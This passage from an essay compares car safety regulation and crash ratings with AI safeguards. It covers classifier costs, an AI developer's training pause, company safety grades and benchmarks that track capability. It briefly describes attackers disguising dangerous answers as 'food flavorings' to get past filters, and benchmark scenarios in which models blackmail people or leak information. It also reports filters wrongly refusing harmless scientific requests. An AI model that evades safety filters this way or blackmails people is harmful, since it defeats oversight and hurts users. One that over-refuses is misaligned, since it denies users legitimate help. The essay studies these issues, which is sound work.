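Unforeseen technology explains many of the overestimates. In 1986, when the US government first estimated the cost of phasing out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody could yet make the coolant HFC-134a commercially. From 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used it. Forecasters also expected the equipment that cleans sulphur dioxide from power station smoke to remove 80% to 85% of the gas, but it typically removed about 95%. Regulators tend to leave such progress out of their estimates because they often have to show that companies can comply, which is hard to do with technology that does not yet exist.

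Engineers need time to invent cheaper methods, though, and they often get it because a company warns that a rule would be ruinous and the regulator postpones it. People later cite the warning as a false alarm, but Harrington and colleagues think the cost would often have been closer to the forecast if the regulator had acted at once. This matters for AI, where the people most worried about the technology want precautions within months. Delay doesn't always lower the cost. The EPA's programme for testing and repairing polluting cars started years late and still cost more than forecast.

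Other rules cost less than forecast because companies did less than the regulator had planned. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. Factories met a lead standard largely by giving workers protective gear, and the air in the plants remained heavily contaminated. In such cases, the economists write, "Society pays less, and it gets less." An AI law could look cheap for the same reason. Under SB 53, each developer writes its own safety framework, so compliance might cost a developer little only because it promised little.

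Regulators' procedures also raise cost forecasts. Agencies sometimes calculate the most a rule could cost, and they may drop a requirement at the last minute without revising the estimate. Companies complain loudly when a forecast is too low, but nobody has as strong a reason to correct one that is too high.

### Simpson's objection

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues that the usual evidence for biased forecasts does not establish a bias. Researchers often divide each forecast by the measured cost and average the results. Suppose that a rule will cost either $50 million or $150 million, with equal probability. The best forecast is the average, $100 million. If the rule turns out cheap, the forecast was twice the cost, and if it turns out expensive, the forecast was two thirds of the cost. The average ratio is

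½ × (100/50) + ½ × (100/150) = 1.33.

Judged by the ratio of forecast to actual cost, the forecasts appear to be a third too high, yet a government that issued many such rules would pay on average exactly what it had forecast. The two measures differ because a cost below the forecast raises the ratio by more than an equally large overrun lowers it.

Counting overestimates can also mislead if most rules cost a little less than the average and a few cost far more. Simpson illustrates this by multiplying a unit cost by a number of units, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average product is 0.25, but about 59% of the products fall below it. Someone who always forecast the average would therefore overestimate about 59% of the time, despite being right on average.

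This objection weakens the result for total costs but does not eliminate it. If estimates within 25% of the actual cost count as accurate, Simpson's example would have about three overestimates for every two underestimates, whereas Harrington and his colleagues found six for every one. Noncompliance accounts for some of this gap, and costs could also be more skewed than in the example. Unit costs under federal rules show no such gap.

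Simpson also tested for bias directly, using the 18 rules with usable figures for both forecast and measured total costs. If forecasts were unbiased, a line fitted through the pairs should have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, so the data are consistent with no bias, but 18 rules are too few to rule out moderate bias. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warns against treating this result as strong evidence that forecasts are unbiased.

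The individual errors are more striking than their average. One rule cost nearly five times its forecast, and another less than a tenth. A government would have little basis for cutting every regulator's estimate by a third, and doing so would still leave it badly wrong about many rules. It has better grounds for discounting estimates from the companies it regulates.

### What later studies of 13 rules found

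More recent evidence is also mixed. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA regulations and reached no general conclusion about whether cost forecasts are too high or too low. The EPA probably overestimated unit costs for four rules, at least for some of the companies covered, and underestimated them for at least two. Only three rules had useful evidence on total costs. Two of those forecasts were probably too high and one was about right.

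The EPA accurately forecast the total cost of the sulphur dioxide programme. It predicted $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and the programme cost $700 million to $900 million a year in 1995 and 1996. People often cite the programme as proof that forecasts are inflated, but the famous tenfold error was in industry's forecast of the cost per ton. Industry had predicted costs of up to $1,500 for each ton of sulphur dioxide removed, and by 1999 companies were trading permits to emit a ton for about $150.

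Regulators were much worse at predicting what companies would do. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the EPA had not expected. One rule limited toxic fumes from painting cars. The agency expected most plants to install expensive equipment to treat the fumes, but carmakers worked with their suppliers to change the paint and used the new paint across their factories. Because each company negotiated for all its plants at once, the change was also cheaper per plant.

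Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated new technology. When the EPA tightened the limit on arsenic in drinking water, its forecast left out an iron-based filter material that engineers were still testing in pilot projects, and many water systems later used it. For a fuel mandate, the agency counted on cellulosic ethanol, which is made from grasses and agricultural waste, but producers never made it at commercial scale. Fuel companies turned to other biofuels, and the agency had to revise the required quantities. Fraas and colleagues conclude that this failure raised the cost of the mandate, though nobody has measured by how much. An AI safety mandate that assumes a method researchers have yet to invent would run the same risk.

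### How NHTSA prices a car part

NHTSA can measure the cost of car safety equipment by taking it apart. Its contractors buy matching cars from before and after a standard, dismantle the affected parts and weigh each component. They then estimate the materials, labour time and machinery needed to make it. The agency multiplies the direct cost by 1.51 to cover the maker's overheads, research and profit, as well as the dealer's margin. This procedure also helps to separate the cost of safety changes from the cost of styling changes, since a door may have become heavier for reasons unrelated to the standard.

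*Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS* (Simons, 2024) used these teardowns to estimate that equipment linked to the federal standards added 239 pounds and $2,428, or 9.2% of the price, to the average 2019 passenger car. In 1968, such equipment added $352, also in 2019 dollars. Most parts became cheaper as makers gained experience, but the total rose because NHTSA kept adding requirements and carmakers kept adding equipment. The alignment tax could also rise as developers add precautions, even if each one gets cheaper.

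Teardowns are good evidence of what equipment costs but weaker evidence of how quickly it gets cheaper. Simons models the decline with a learning curve, in which cost falls as cumulative production rises. For several standards without a teardown, the estimate relies on NHTSA's own forecasts, so it cannot be used to check them. Teardowns also require a product that an outsider can buy and take apart.

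### The falling cost of an AI filter

A filter on a chatbot's conversations is the AI precaution most like a car part. It is usually a separate, smaller model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system, built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company tested it with 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing cost by 23.7%. In January 2026, Anthropic put the extra cost of a new version at about 1%.

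The two percentages have different baselines. Anthropic calculated the 23.7% against an unguarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 is more expensive to run, so the same filter adds a smaller percentage to its running cost. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because it measures four filter systems against Anthropic's older design. The newest needed 3.5% as much extra computing as that design. Since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%, most of the fall looks like a real engineering gain. The exact ratio is uncertain because the systems guarded different Claude models.

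| Filter system | Extra computing (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the answer together with the question | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter for everything, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
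| Probe for everything, stronger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The refusal figures need more caution. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its filters had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The difference was not statistically significant. The 2026 figure of 0.05% is the share of queries that the new system flagged in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during a trial alongside the live service. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change as an 87% drop, but the table shows a fall of about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

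Before the researchers developed the system that needed less computing, they built a filter that checked both sides of the conversation. Attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers, for instance by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings", and a filter that checked only the answer could miss this. The new filter more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but it needed 50% more computing than the old design.

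They then divided the work between two filters. A cheap filter checks every conversation and passes a fraction f of them to a strong one. If the filters cost c₁ and c₂ per conversation, the average cost is c₁ + f × c₂. In their first version, the cheap filter cost about a third as much as the strong one and passed on 10% of traffic, so the system cost about 43% as much as running the strong filter on everything. Newer underlying models and more efficient software reduced the cost further.

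The last large reduction in computation came from replacing the lightweight filter with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the chatbot produces internally as it writes. The chatbot produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

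Engineers thus lowered the filter's cost, as Harrington and his colleagues describe in other industries. An estimate of a filter mandate's cost based on the February 2025 figure would have been about twenty times too high within a year. However, the 23.7% was a measurement of an early product, and nobody had issued it as a forecast of what a law would cost.

NHTSA's multiplier covers a carmaker's research, but Anthropic's 1% figure covers only computing. It excludes the researchers' salaries and the more than 1,700 hours that testers spent trying to defeat the new system. The filter covers a small set of weapons, and other dangers would need other filters. A crash barrier stays the same from year to year, but people who attack a filter learn from its failures, so a developer may have to spend again to keep the same protection.

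A regulator also couldn't check the figure with a teardown. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of the same idea by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, gave illustrative costs for some methods because the true ones depended on confidential details of Anthropic's model. NHTSA can buy a car from a dealer, but someone pricing an AI safeguard needs the developer's cooperation or access to its systems.

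### Forecasts for AI laws

Forecasts of what AI laws will cost already differ widely. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its proposed AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and that checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000. Most of that sum was for a quality-management system, which it assumed the business would have to build from nothing. Its figure therefore resembles the worst-case estimates that Harrington and his colleagues describe.

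The EU has postponed these duties, so nobody can yet compare either forecast with experience. The duties also cover uses such as software for screening job applicants, so their cost would reveal little about the cost of making a frontier model safe. Forecasts for California's SB 1047 will remain untested because Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. As Simpson notes, this is a general weakness of the historical record, since researchers can check forecasts only for rules that governments issued, and governments may have abandoned some rules because they looked too expensive.

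SB 53 is in force, and the paperwork it requires should cost a frontier developer little. A team of twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, a small sum for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. The law could cost much more if a company's published framework obliged it to hold back a model, and an estimate based on paperwork alone would not include that cost.

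### Delay, withheld abilities and unfinished research

The main burden of a precaution can be delay, as in an example from Anthropic. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment first. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

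*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the pause "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be a minor delay in designing a car, but an AI developer with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it. A commenter on the post, RogerDearnaley, adds that Anthropic is moving many researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work. The company has published no estimate of the financial cost of these measures, and it would be hard to make one without knowing what its rivals will release in the meantime.

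The public benefit may be much smaller than the company's sacrifice suggests. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. So short a postponement is plausible because other companies kept training and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. But the estimate leaves out any improvement in security or alignment, which is what Anthropic wanted the time for. If it achieves either, the delay will have been worth more than two or three days.

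Engineers can make a filter more efficient, but they have less control over how much a company loses by waiting, which depends on what competitors do. If every serious competitor had to wait the same six weeks, Anthropic would keep its lead and lose mainly the revenue from selling the new model earlier. A mandate could therefore reduce each company's losses from delay without any new technology, whereas a mandate for a car part lowers the part's cost mostly by increasing production.

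Amodei also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay). Such a rule might delay a developer by a few weeks if researchers already had a suitable method for making the improvements. If they still had to find one, the delay could last years, and spending more would not guarantee an earlier date.

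Mandates that depend on new technology have both succeeded and failed. The CFC phase-out succeeded at low cost in car air conditioning because chemists found a substitute they could manufacture. The ethanol mandate failed to produce the fuel its drafters had counted on. AI developers have some methods for making models behave as intended, but if Arbel is right that AI still lacks an equivalent of the three-point seat belt, a strict alignment requirement would probably be closer to the ethanol case. A forecaster could estimate how much a company would spend on research under such a requirement, but not when the research would succeed.

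The value of withheld abilities is hard to estimate for a different reason. When OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its customers lost whatever that model could have done for them until a successor appeared. A filter's mistaken refusals also withhold useful abilities, and the average rate can hide which users are affected most. Cunningham, Wei and their colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did. A refusal rate of 0.05% across all users could therefore be much higher for a biologist. Better training may reduce these mistakes, but some knowledge is useful for both medicine and weapons, and a developer that withholds it from attackers will sometimes withhold it from scientists.

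### Which AI precautions have a car part's costs

Filters come closest to the industrial cases, because a developer can measure their running cost and engineers have already reduced it. Testing is similar in some ways. If the testers of Anthropic's latest filter had charged $200 an hour, their 1,700 hours would have cost about $340,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Automated tests should also become cheaper as computing does. A failed test costs more than the testing itself, because the developer must then repair the model, restrict it or give up the release.

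Protecting a model's weights takes both money and time. A company can buy secure hardware and hire guards at a known price, and suppliers could make the hardware more cheaply if every developer had to use it. But limiting access to the weights slows researchers down, and Anthropic cited security as one of its two reasons for delaying training.

The historical record on costs is most useful for setting narrow requirements, such as a filter that must block a stated share of attacks while refusing no more than a stated share of harmless requests. A regulator could ask several developers for their costs, expect their forecasts to be too high, and revise the requirement as measurements came in. For a rule that forbids training until a model's alignment meets a higher standard, the regulator would first need to estimate how long the research will take, and studies of past rules offer no reliable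 way to do that.

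## Safety ratings and what buyers do with them

A carmaker may spend money on safety that no rule requires if a better rating brings in enough buyers. Crash ratings have given carmakers this incentive to protect the people inside a car, but a much weaker one to protect pedestrians. Many of the severe harms people expect from AI would also fall on someone other than the customer. In addition, many AI tests published as safety tests largely measure how capable a model is, a problem that crash testers mostly avoid.

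### How a crash rating works

NHTSA set up the US crash rating programme in 1978, after Congress told it to give car buyers comparative safety information. The agency crashes new cars under identical conditions, with dummies inside that record the forces a person would experience, and publishes the results. Few buyers could interpret the readings, so after a request from Congress in 1992 the agency adopted a simpler star rating. In the 1990s a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended a safety label for new cars and said buyers needed the information well before they reached the dealer. The 2005 transport act that led to the stability control rule also required carmakers to print the stars on the window sticker.

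The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit that US insurers fund, runs a second programme. Insurers pay for injuries and repairs, so they save money when cars protect people better. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes the institute's side-impact test. A 1,500-kilogram barrier hits a stationary car at 50 kilometres an hour. Engineers measure how close the pillar between the front and rear doors comes to the driver's seat, and how badly the impact would have injured a person's head, neck, torso and pelvis. They grade each measurement good, acceptable, marginal or poor, then combine these into an overall grade for the test. A car that does well enough across the institute's tests wins a Top Safety Pick award, which carmakers often advertise.

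Raters make their tests harder as cars improve. In 2012 the institute added a crash in which only the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Cars scored "marginal" on average. Carmakers then changed the structure of 97 models, and three quarters of these earned "good" by 2016. The institute suspected that companies had strengthened only the side it tested, so in 2017 it began testing the passenger's side as well. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (good), the cars it tested that year averaged 2.3 on the passenger's side and 3.4 on the driver's side. Carmakers had designed for the test, which improved the cars but left some passengers less protected than the driver.

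### Why most cars score well

When Euro NCAP, the main European rating programme, began testing in the 1990s, the average car earned two stars for protecting its occupants. By 2008, according to the European Transport Safety Council, 90% of the cars Euro NCAP tested earned four or five. Stricter European rules contributed to the improvement. But when nearly every car scores well, buyers can no longer use the score to choose between them. In the United States, most cars now earn four or five stars from NHTSA, and the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program* calls the rating "a mere participation trophy".

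Stars and awards also hide differences between cars on the same side of a threshold. Liu and colleagues found that buyers responded to the insurers' award but not measurably to the more detailed scores. Carmakers therefore gain little by going beyond the threshold, and on some measurements in the side-impact test, cars clustered just inside the limit for a better grade. The researchers also built a continuous score from crash-test measurements and death records, then simulated how buyers would respond to it. Simulated deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States, because some buyers switched to safer models. The reduction was 5.2% when carmakers could change their prices. Both figures assume that carmakers don't change their designs.

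Death records alone are a poor check on a car's safety rating, because careful drivers seem to prefer highly rated cars. Among car models from 2012 to 2018, award winners had 7.88 driver deaths per million cars each quarter, compared with 9.95 for other cars, a difference of 21%. But Liu and colleagues estimate that driving habits alone make drivers of award-winning cars about 22% less likely to die. A company that chooses an AI model for its safety rating may also supervise the model more closely, so a low incident rate among such companies would not prove that the model was safer.

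### How much a rating changes sales

The best evidence that ratings sell cars comes from Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*. A simple comparison of sales would exaggerate the effect of a safety award, because a car that wins one may also sell well for other reasons. To separate the two, Duong and Scott used the insurers' institute's almost yearly changes to its award criteria. In 2018, for example, winners needed at least an "acceptable" grade on one test for which the 2017 criteria had set no minimum, so the same test results could win an award in 2017 but not in 2018.

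Duong and Scott applied this comparison to new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019 and found that, with test results held constant, an award raised demand for a model by about 11%. As a check, they applied the criteria of earlier years to the same cars and found no meaningful effect on sales, which suggests that buyers were responding to the award itself. The 11% includes the effect of advertising, since carmakers and dealers promote their awards, but a company deciding whether to pay for a stronger frame cares about the combined effect.

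An older survey gives a similar figure but is much weaker evidence. On 16 May 2013 the insurers' institute published crash test results for small SUVs, in which the Subaru Forester won an award and the Jeep Patriot got the lowest grade. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013) reports interviews with managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships. Forester sales rose 14% from the week before the announcement to the week after. But sales of all Subaru models rose 11%, so either the result helped the whole brand or sales rose for other reasons. Only some dealers gave sales figures, and the institute was assessing the value of its own ratings.

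The Jeep's sales fell by only 2%, and 12% of Jeep dealers said more customers were mentioning the company's recent crash tests, compared with 77% of Subaru dealers. Companies advertise good results and have good reason to keep quiet about bad ones. A voluntary AI rating would probably also reward the best developers without hurting the worst ones much.

Ratings look less important in surveys of buyers than in sales data. Transport for NSW's *Consumers' Perceptions of Vehicle Safety* (2024) asked 2,008 people in New South Wales, Australia, who had recently bought a car or planned to, which three things influenced their choice most. Only 7% named the official crash rating, while 20% named safety features and 38% named price. Many assumed that all cars were reasonably safe, and 59% thought a driver's skill mattered more than the car's safety features for avoiding a crash.

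These answers are compatible with an 11% increase in demand. The average model in the Texas study had 0.6% of the market, so an award would raise its share to about 0.66%, or six more buyers in every 10,000. A rating can therefore influence a carmaker even if most customers ignore it, as long as a few who are choosing between similar models pay attention.

Buyers who assume that all cars are reasonably safe are partly right, because every new car has to meet mandatory standards. AI customers have less reason to assume that every widely sold model is safe, since the laws now in force mostly require developers to publish plans and report incidents.

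### When the harm falls on someone else

Crash ratings mostly concern the buyer's own survival. Pedestrian protection is a better guide to the harms AI causes to third parties. Euro NCAP scored it separately for years, but carmakers largely neglected that score. In August 2008, Euro NCAP said that 67% of the models tested the year before had earned just two stars for pedestrian protection and none had earned four (The Auto Channel, 2008). Most of the same cars protected their occupants well, and Euro NCAP feared that manufacturers were pursuing high occupant scores to attract customers and neglecting other areas. The European Commission called the industry's response on pedestrians "very poor" and expected it to improve only with legislation.

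Euro NCAP responded by combining the scores. From 2009 a car got one overall rating, and it needed a minimum pedestrian score to earn five stars. Euro NCAP (2010) announced that this minimum would rise from 25% to 40% that year. The Chevrolet Cruze, for example, scored 96% in 2009 for protecting adults in the car and 34% for protecting pedestrians. Its pedestrian score met the five-star requirement for 2009 but would have been too low in 2010.

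A buyer who cares only about the number of stars thus pays for pedestrian protection too. The European Union tightened its own pedestrian rules over the same period, so we cannot credit the overall rating with all of the later improvements. Paine, writing about the Australian programme, reports that the industry had said high-seat vehicles such as pickups would do poorly in pedestrian tests. Soon afterwards, a Ford Ranger pickup earned the highest pedestrian score Euro NCAP had yet given any vehicle.

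The United States has been much slower. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) added tests that simulate a car hitting a pedestrian from the side at 40 kilometres an hour. NHTSA planned at first to list the cars that met a minimum, whereas Euro NCAP gives comparative scores. The agency intended to start with 2026 models, but Insurance Journal (2025) reports that it postponed the change by a year after carmakers requested a delay, complaining that it had not published its test procedures. NHTSA also planned to assess automatic braking for pedestrians, but Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)* explains that a car with this system would earn a separate check mark that does not affect its stars.

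A rating can even increase harm to other people by giving buyers accurate information. Heavier cars protect their occupants better but are more dangerous to everyone else. Duong and Scott estimate that in a collision between two cars, each extra 1,000 pounds in the other car raises the risk of death by 31% of the average risk. US crash ratings leave weight out because the tests drive cars into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting another car of equal weight. If the ratings included weight, buyers would respond to a 100-pound rise in the average car's weight by choosing cars about 7 pounds heavier. Duong and Scott put the immediate cost of the additional deaths at up to $215 million and conclude that leaving weight out benefits the public.

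AI customers face a similar conflict over refusals, since a filter that stops attackers also blocks some scientists. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that those better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones. If a rating covered only mistaken refusals, customers would tend to choose models that also refuse fewer dangerous requests. Developers can reduce this conflict with better filters, as Anthropic did, but a rating would reward them for it only if it covered both harmless requests refused and harmful requests accepted.

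### Grades for AI companies

The best-known rating of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

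| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

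"Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including its research on keeping them under control. "Current harms" covers the behaviour of its present models and matters such as user privacy, past incidents and military work. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results for a company's models. Most of the others concern the company's conduct, such as whether it protects whistleblowers, publishes a safety framework or lets outsiders test a model before release.

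The grades are therefore closer to a judgment of a carmaker's management than to a crash rating. Meta came fourth overall but scored lower on current harms than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so a customer who relied on the overall grade could pick a worse-behaved product. For external harm, grading conduct may be more useful, because a company's security and its willingness to delay a release affect the public even though its customers never see them.

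The Future of Life Institute's ratings rest on weaker evidence than crash tests, however. NHTSA buys cars and crashes them, while the institute relies mainly on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It acknowledges that it has to take official reports as truthful, cannot assess how well companies protect their model weights, and often cannot distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure. Some indicators also measure cooperation with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement it organised in 2025 against building superintelligence. Better audits could correct much of this if companies gave auditors access.

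Carmakers redesigned dozens of models within a few years of a new crash test, but there are only slight signs that the index has influenced AI developers in the same way. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but it also had approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union as a reason to publish. Companies have retreated from their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some said that whether they paused would depend on what competitors did. Customers barely notice the index's grades, so a better grade would give a company little reason to give up a lead over a rival.

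### Ratings of AI products

A rating of a model's behaviour is closer to a crash rating, because anyone with access to the model can run the test. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, publishes one for made-up answers. It asks models difficult factual questions and calculates a hallucination rate, which is how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. The rate ranges from 0% for a model that always admits it does not know to 100% for one that always guesses.

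A customer still needs to know how many questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest, so it gives false answers to 6% of all questions. A second model answers 40% correctly and guesses wrongly on only 12% of the rest, which comes to 7.2% of all questions. The second model has a much lower hallucination rate but gives false answers slightly more often. A customer might prefer either one, depending on the work, so the firm's hallucination rate is most useful alongside its accuracy figures.

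False answers mostly harm the customer or the people the customer serves. A law firm that submits invented cases to a court suffers for it, so it has the same kind of reason to check a rating for false answers that a driver has for checking a crash score. The car evidence suggests that developers would respond if even a small share of customers checked the rating. That evidence is much less encouraging for ratings of how well a model resists helping a terrorist, because few customers would pay extra for that resistance.

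### Safety tests that measure capability

Many AI safety tests have a more basic fault, which is that their scores closely track general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) documented this across dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They gave each model a capability score by combining its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weights that best separated the models from one another. They then compared the ranking on each safety test with the ranking by capability, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

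For 26 chat models, the correlation between capability and test score was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. It was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which scores how well a model holds a conversation and which researchers had used as a measure of alignment. Several tests of bias had weak correlations, between −0.37 and 0.33. For a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, the correlation was −0.67, so more capable models tended to behave worse.

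A safety rating based on TruthfulQA would reward a developer for training a larger model, even if the developer did no safety work. Users would benefit from the more accurate answers, but the developer already had a commercial reason to provide them. The same increase in ability could make the model more useful to a criminal, so the rating and the danger to the public could both go up. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when a company presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their examples include Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure, although scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with general capability.

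A test can measure safety well and still correlate highly with capability, because the companies with the most money may build the most capable models and also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not make a test good. Even so, if a test mostly repeats the capability ranking, buyers learn little from it beyond what an ordinary leaderboard shows.

Desai and colleagues found the same problem in newer models. Their main analysis used 48 of the 56 benchmarks for which they collected results. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same supposed quality. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was strongly negative, with more capable models scoring worse. The main exceptions were tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they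 wrongly refuse harmless ones, since the two measured distinct things.

One question in the bias test BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests better than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in the documents that companies publish with a new model, so a reader could easily mistake better reasoning for less prejudice.

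A test's results can depend more on how it is scored than on what it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a format, such as multiple choice or grading by another AI model, predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a subject did. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compared five safety benchmarks, also found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of questions. Rankings in the middle of the field were unstable, so a company with an average product could often find a test on which it scored well.

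### An answer that beats five real models

A badly chosen score can reward a model for doing nothing useful. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which gives a model 571 records of AI agents at work and asks whether each record shows unsafe behaviour. The headline score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

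F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that answers "unsafe" every time, without reading the records, catches every unsafe one, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527, and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A crash-test rating would have the same flaw if a car could earn a good score by sounding its alarm constantly.

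Another test, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Among the 18 models that took three of the tests, the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score. On R-Judge it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour, calling 96% of the harmless records unsafe. Its weak abilities may have helped it on AgentHarm, and a more capable version that was just as likely to attempt harmful tasks could score much worse.

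Wang and colleagues also show how easily small samples mislead. In their first seven models, a good score on AgentHarm went with a poor score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Similarly, in the first group of 21 models, more knowledgeable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, but the relationship was much weaker in a larger group of 40. These results don't show that more capable models are generally safer or more dangerous.

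### Comparing models of similar capability

Crash raters solved a similar problem by limiting comparisons to cars of similar weight. NHTSA tells buyers to compare overall ratings only between cars of the same class that weigh within 250 pounds of each other, so a carmaker can't earn more stars just by building a heavier car. AI raters could likewise compare each model with others of similar capability, and give credit only for safety beyond what its capability would predict.

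Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that such a rating would still separate good developers from bad ones. Among 41 models from 12 organisations, those with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety. Once the researchers adjusted for those scores, the developer's identity was associated with roughly a third of the variation in the blackmail scenarios and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The exact shares are uncertain because each developer contributed only a few models and knowledge tests do not capture a model's skill at long tasks.

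A rating of this kind would be fairer to developers, but it could mislead the public. A five-star truck can still kill the driver of a small car, and a model that is safe for its capability class may be more dangerous than a poorly rated model that can do very little. A government deciding whether to allow a release needs to know the total risk. Comparing models within a class better suits a buyer who has already decided how capable a model must be.

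Even good AI tests would leave some uncertainty, as crash tests do. The National Academies committee noted that NHTSA crashed only one car of each model and published no margin of error. It doubted that crash scores would ever closely match deaths on the road, but thought experts could create a useful summary rating if they admitted the uncertainty. AI raters can repeat their tests far more cheaply than crash testers, so they have less excuse for omitting the margin of error.

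### Large buyers and insurers

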